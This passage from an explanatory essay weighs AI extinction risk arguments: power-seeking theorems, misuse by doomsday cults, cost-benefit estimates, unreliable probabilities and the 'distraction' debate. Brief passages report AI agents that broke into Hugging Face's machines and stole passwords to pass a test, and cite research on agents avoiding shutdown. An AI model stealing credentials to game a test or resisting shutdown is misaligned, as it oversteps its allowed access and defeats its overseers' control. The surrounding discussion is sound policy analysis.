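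Later work tries to close this gap. In a forum discussion of the theorems, Elstner agreed that Turner's results are about selecting from a whole collection of possible agents, but pointed out that Victoria Krakovna's extend towards particular trained agents. In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent ends up with some goal compatible with the rewards it received in training, and show that it is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they also assume that training picks at random among the compatible goals, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies again.

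Thorstad is right about the theorems. They show that having options is useful, which few people doubted, but they don't predict what a trained system will do. Those who expect power-seeking have better evidence now than in 2021. The agents that took over Hugging Face's machines were pursuing a test score, which is goal pursuit by any reasonable standard. But stealing passwords to pass a test is still far from permanently disempowering humanity, and neither the theorems nor the incidents show how many systems would go that far.

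### Danger from AI that does what it is told

Nielsen takes the danger seriously but thinks both sides have spent too long arguing about whether AI will go rogue. He cares about how much power artificial superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether a machine or a person. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss existential risk altogether, as some people do, because a machine takeover seems implausible.

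Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system to design a virus and help release it. An aligned system would presumably refuse, but armed forces will want systems without such limits, as will some open-source developers and people who think the truth should always be available. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

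One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, recruited more than 10,000 people in Japan, including some with scientific training. Some of its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. They made nerve gas and killed dozens of people in their attacks. They were willing to do more harm but lacked the competence, which superintelligence could supply.

This is based on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technology is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". One candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria. Several scientists who had been working towards creating them stopped and published a warning.

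The risk from a recipe for ruin depends heavily on how many people have access to it. Suppose that each holder has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1% with ten holders and 63% with 10,000. Aligning any one system perfectly would hardly change the 63% figure.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research can increase the danger. Training on human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped develop to align models, made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular. Its success drew money and talent into the race for more powerful AI. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and says he has never hoped so badly to be wrong.

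That charge is hard to assess, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced if the chatbots had been less polite. Nor does it imply that alignment is unimportant, and Nielsen doesn't say so. In a postscript he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer needs strong arms to reach the Olympics but won't get there by lifting weights all day.

The weakest part of Nielsen's argument is the idea that such a recipe exists. He says that nobody yet knows of one, and a world without any would be much safer than he fears. He also takes seriously the reply that institutions usually catch up with new dangers, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses and use advanced AI for defence. Nielsen expects this to work for a while, but he worries that capabilities could jump faster than institutions adapt.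 Experts may not see the jump coming, just as Admiral William Leahy, who spoke "as an expert in explosives", assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Most of the other objections don't apply to this version of the danger, because a cultist with a superintelligent assistant is dangerous even if the assistant has no wants, shares its developers' values imperfectly or not at all, and never seeks power. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that human institutions can control what people do with a technology, does apply. Yet the two sides recommend similar measures. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience becomes central, and Nielsen wants more people to build defences and better government outside the AI companies. They disagree mainly about how much time there is to do this.

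## How should a possible extinction weigh against harm that is happening now?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%, would save 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, lives in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. The effort would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise would make no difference to whether humanity survived.

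### A small chance of saving everyone

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts US road deaths at about 41,000 a year. If new traffic-signal software were certain to prevent a tenth of them, it would save about 41,000 lives over ten years. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a measure against extinction would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000.

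This doesn't settle how to spend the next dollar, because that also depends on what each measure costs. If the signals cost $1 billion and the measure against extinction cost $400 billion (both invented prices), the signals would save 41 lives per million dollars and the other measure about 20.

The calculation also counts only people alive now. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often add the enormous number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out of office.

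They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, as the US government does for road safety. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would lower the risk of a catastrophe that killed at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

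The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. His rough formula for the share of income *s* that a country should spend is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

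Jones suggests 0.01 for effectiveness, meaning that 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk. He uses a risk of 1% and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8%. His full model supports spending at least 1% of national income a year in most scenarios, without counting future generations. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

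Effectiveness matters as much in this formula as the size of the risk, but people argue mostly about the risk, and nobody has measured effectiveness. If effectiveness were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the recommended share would fall to about 0.02%.

### Probabilities without a base rate

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how estimates of a 10% or 20% chance of AI causing extinction reached lawmakers, investors and millions of other people in September 2026. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of aviation records, but there are no records of AI causing extinction. She argues that averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help, because it only combines baseless numbers into one.

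Narayanan and Kapoor made the case in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI to use in the same way. Scientists have never seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable way to predict how people will develop and govern AI. Estimates therefore depend on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

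A forecaster's record on other questions is little help in judging their estimates of very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take roughly a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and a trillion with another.

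They argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They don't conclude that the risk is zero or that governments should ignore it. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

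### When a tiny chance outweighs everything else

Even when a probability is reliable, multiplying it by the possible loss can let anyone who describes a big enough disaster stop almost any project. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and multiplies the world's population by $5 million a life. With about 6.8 billion people alive at the time, the loss would be $34 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss would be an expected loss of $34 billion, without counting any future lives.

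Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accepts that the problem is real but thinks it has little to do with AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". A 5% chance of death is worrying even without assuming infinite losses.

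Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might make the booster rockets' seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group could run a large statistical trial, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously.

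This answers the comparison with Pascal well, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the claimed probabilities themselves. The shuttle's engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, but no one has built the AI systems that might cause extinction.

Price's other reply is harder to avoid. Doing nothing is one of the options, so a government that refuses to name a probability still makes a choice. Shulman and Thornley suggest that AI safety and governance might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade. At $7 million a life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of about $2.3 quadrillion. Ignoring discounting, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least about one in 230,000. A government that rejects this spending as poor value is acting as though the reduction would be smaller, even if it never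 states a figure. The government might be right, for instance if the research would speed up dangerous AI, as Nielsen fears.

### The charge of distraction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it ignored harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generated.

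Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring present harm was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The statement similarly named immigrants, gig workers and people traumatised by filtering chatbots' outputs as people who should be heard.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She thinks talk of extinction is a convenient way for the executives to avoid addressing known harms, whether or not they are sincere.

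If she is right about that, the important question is how talk of extinction affects other people. It might make the public care less about present harm, or draw laws and money away from it.

### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how such narratives affect the public. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

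In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

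Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how it changed their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
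| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings would fall, but six of the seven rose. The other fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would probably look true by chance even if none were. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. After the same correction, only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was clearly more than chance, so extinction headlines probably had little effect on concern about immediate harms.

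Participants also consistently thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. This was true even of those who had just read about extinction.

Five headlines are little exposure, however, and the experiments don't show what months of alarming news would do. They also measured opinions, not laws or budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says the results count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open who sets the political agenda, who gets funding and which dangers regulators attend to. Unlike a survey participant, a minister who has time for only one AI bill this year has to choose which danger to address.

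### Laws and money

The evidence on legislation is much thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the distraction argument largely unsupported. They note that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

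Thorstad draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same vetoed bill, SB 1047. He takes its passage by the state legislature as a sign of how far concern about existential risk had spread in politics. He also cites the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on that risk. The sum is large, but whether it counts as a distraction depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money, and there is little reason to assume it would have gone to research on biased hospital software.

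In Africa, talk of extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out other concerns. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that when African governments mention safety in their AI policies and statements, they mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They give little attention to the most capable systems. This doesn't show what happens in Washington or London, where people who warn of extinction have more influence.

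Narayanan used to believe the distraction argument but has changed his mind. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying that he was wrong about individual opinion, and that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. The post argues that any damage was done to safety by ethics, because the US administration came to dislike the word "safety" through its association with ethics. Both claims are impressions of people who follow the debate closely, and nobody has tested them as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested the headlines.

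### Measures that serve both concerns

Incident reporting is useful whichever danger worries people more. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports, but Shendruk notes that people submit them by hand and that most describe events already in the news. A legal duty to report could cover both deepfake fraud and an agent that escapes from its test. If OpenAI had been required to report the alarm that went off in June 2026, somebody outside the company might have objected before OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

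Independent testing is also useful against both present harm and possible extinction. Access to hospital software's scores and to patients' medical records let outsiders discover that the software was passing over sick Black patients. METR's investigators needed the same kind of access to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done.

The ability to shut a system down already limits ordinary damage, as when a futures exchange halted trading for five seconds during the flash crash. It would help against a system that threatened humanity only if the system couldn't prevent the shutdown, so here the extreme danger requires more engineering than the everyday one. Both require a plan for what to do after a shutdown, since a hospital that depends on an AI system can't just go without it.

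These measures may also be easier to pass than ones that depend on fear of extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Even campaigners who care only about extinction might therefore be more effective if they talked about other harms.

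Reducing present harm could also lower existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential dangers worse. Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about accumulating harms.

### Where the two compete

Some choices between reducing present harm and preventing extinction remain. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a long-running dispute between the safety and ethics communities over talent, funding and attention, even though both want to understand opaque models and hold their makers to account. If a regulator has only ten inspectors, each one it sends to a hospital leaves one fewer for the leading AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues give the technical example of cleaning biased and abusive material out of training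 data, which may help people now but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

A law's wording can also favour one concern over the other. California's governor objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as harmful. A rule that applied only above a certain size would probably have missed the hospital software.

The conflict is sharpest over slowing AI down, because a delay also postpones the benefits. If waiting a year for better medicines led to 100,000 deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0012 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. That reduction looks small, but a delay in one country might not lower the risk at all if other countries kept developing AI.

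Economic models differ on how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that very advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and still finds it worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also made them live longer. Extra money matters less to rich people, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Someone who is seriously ill now might accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.
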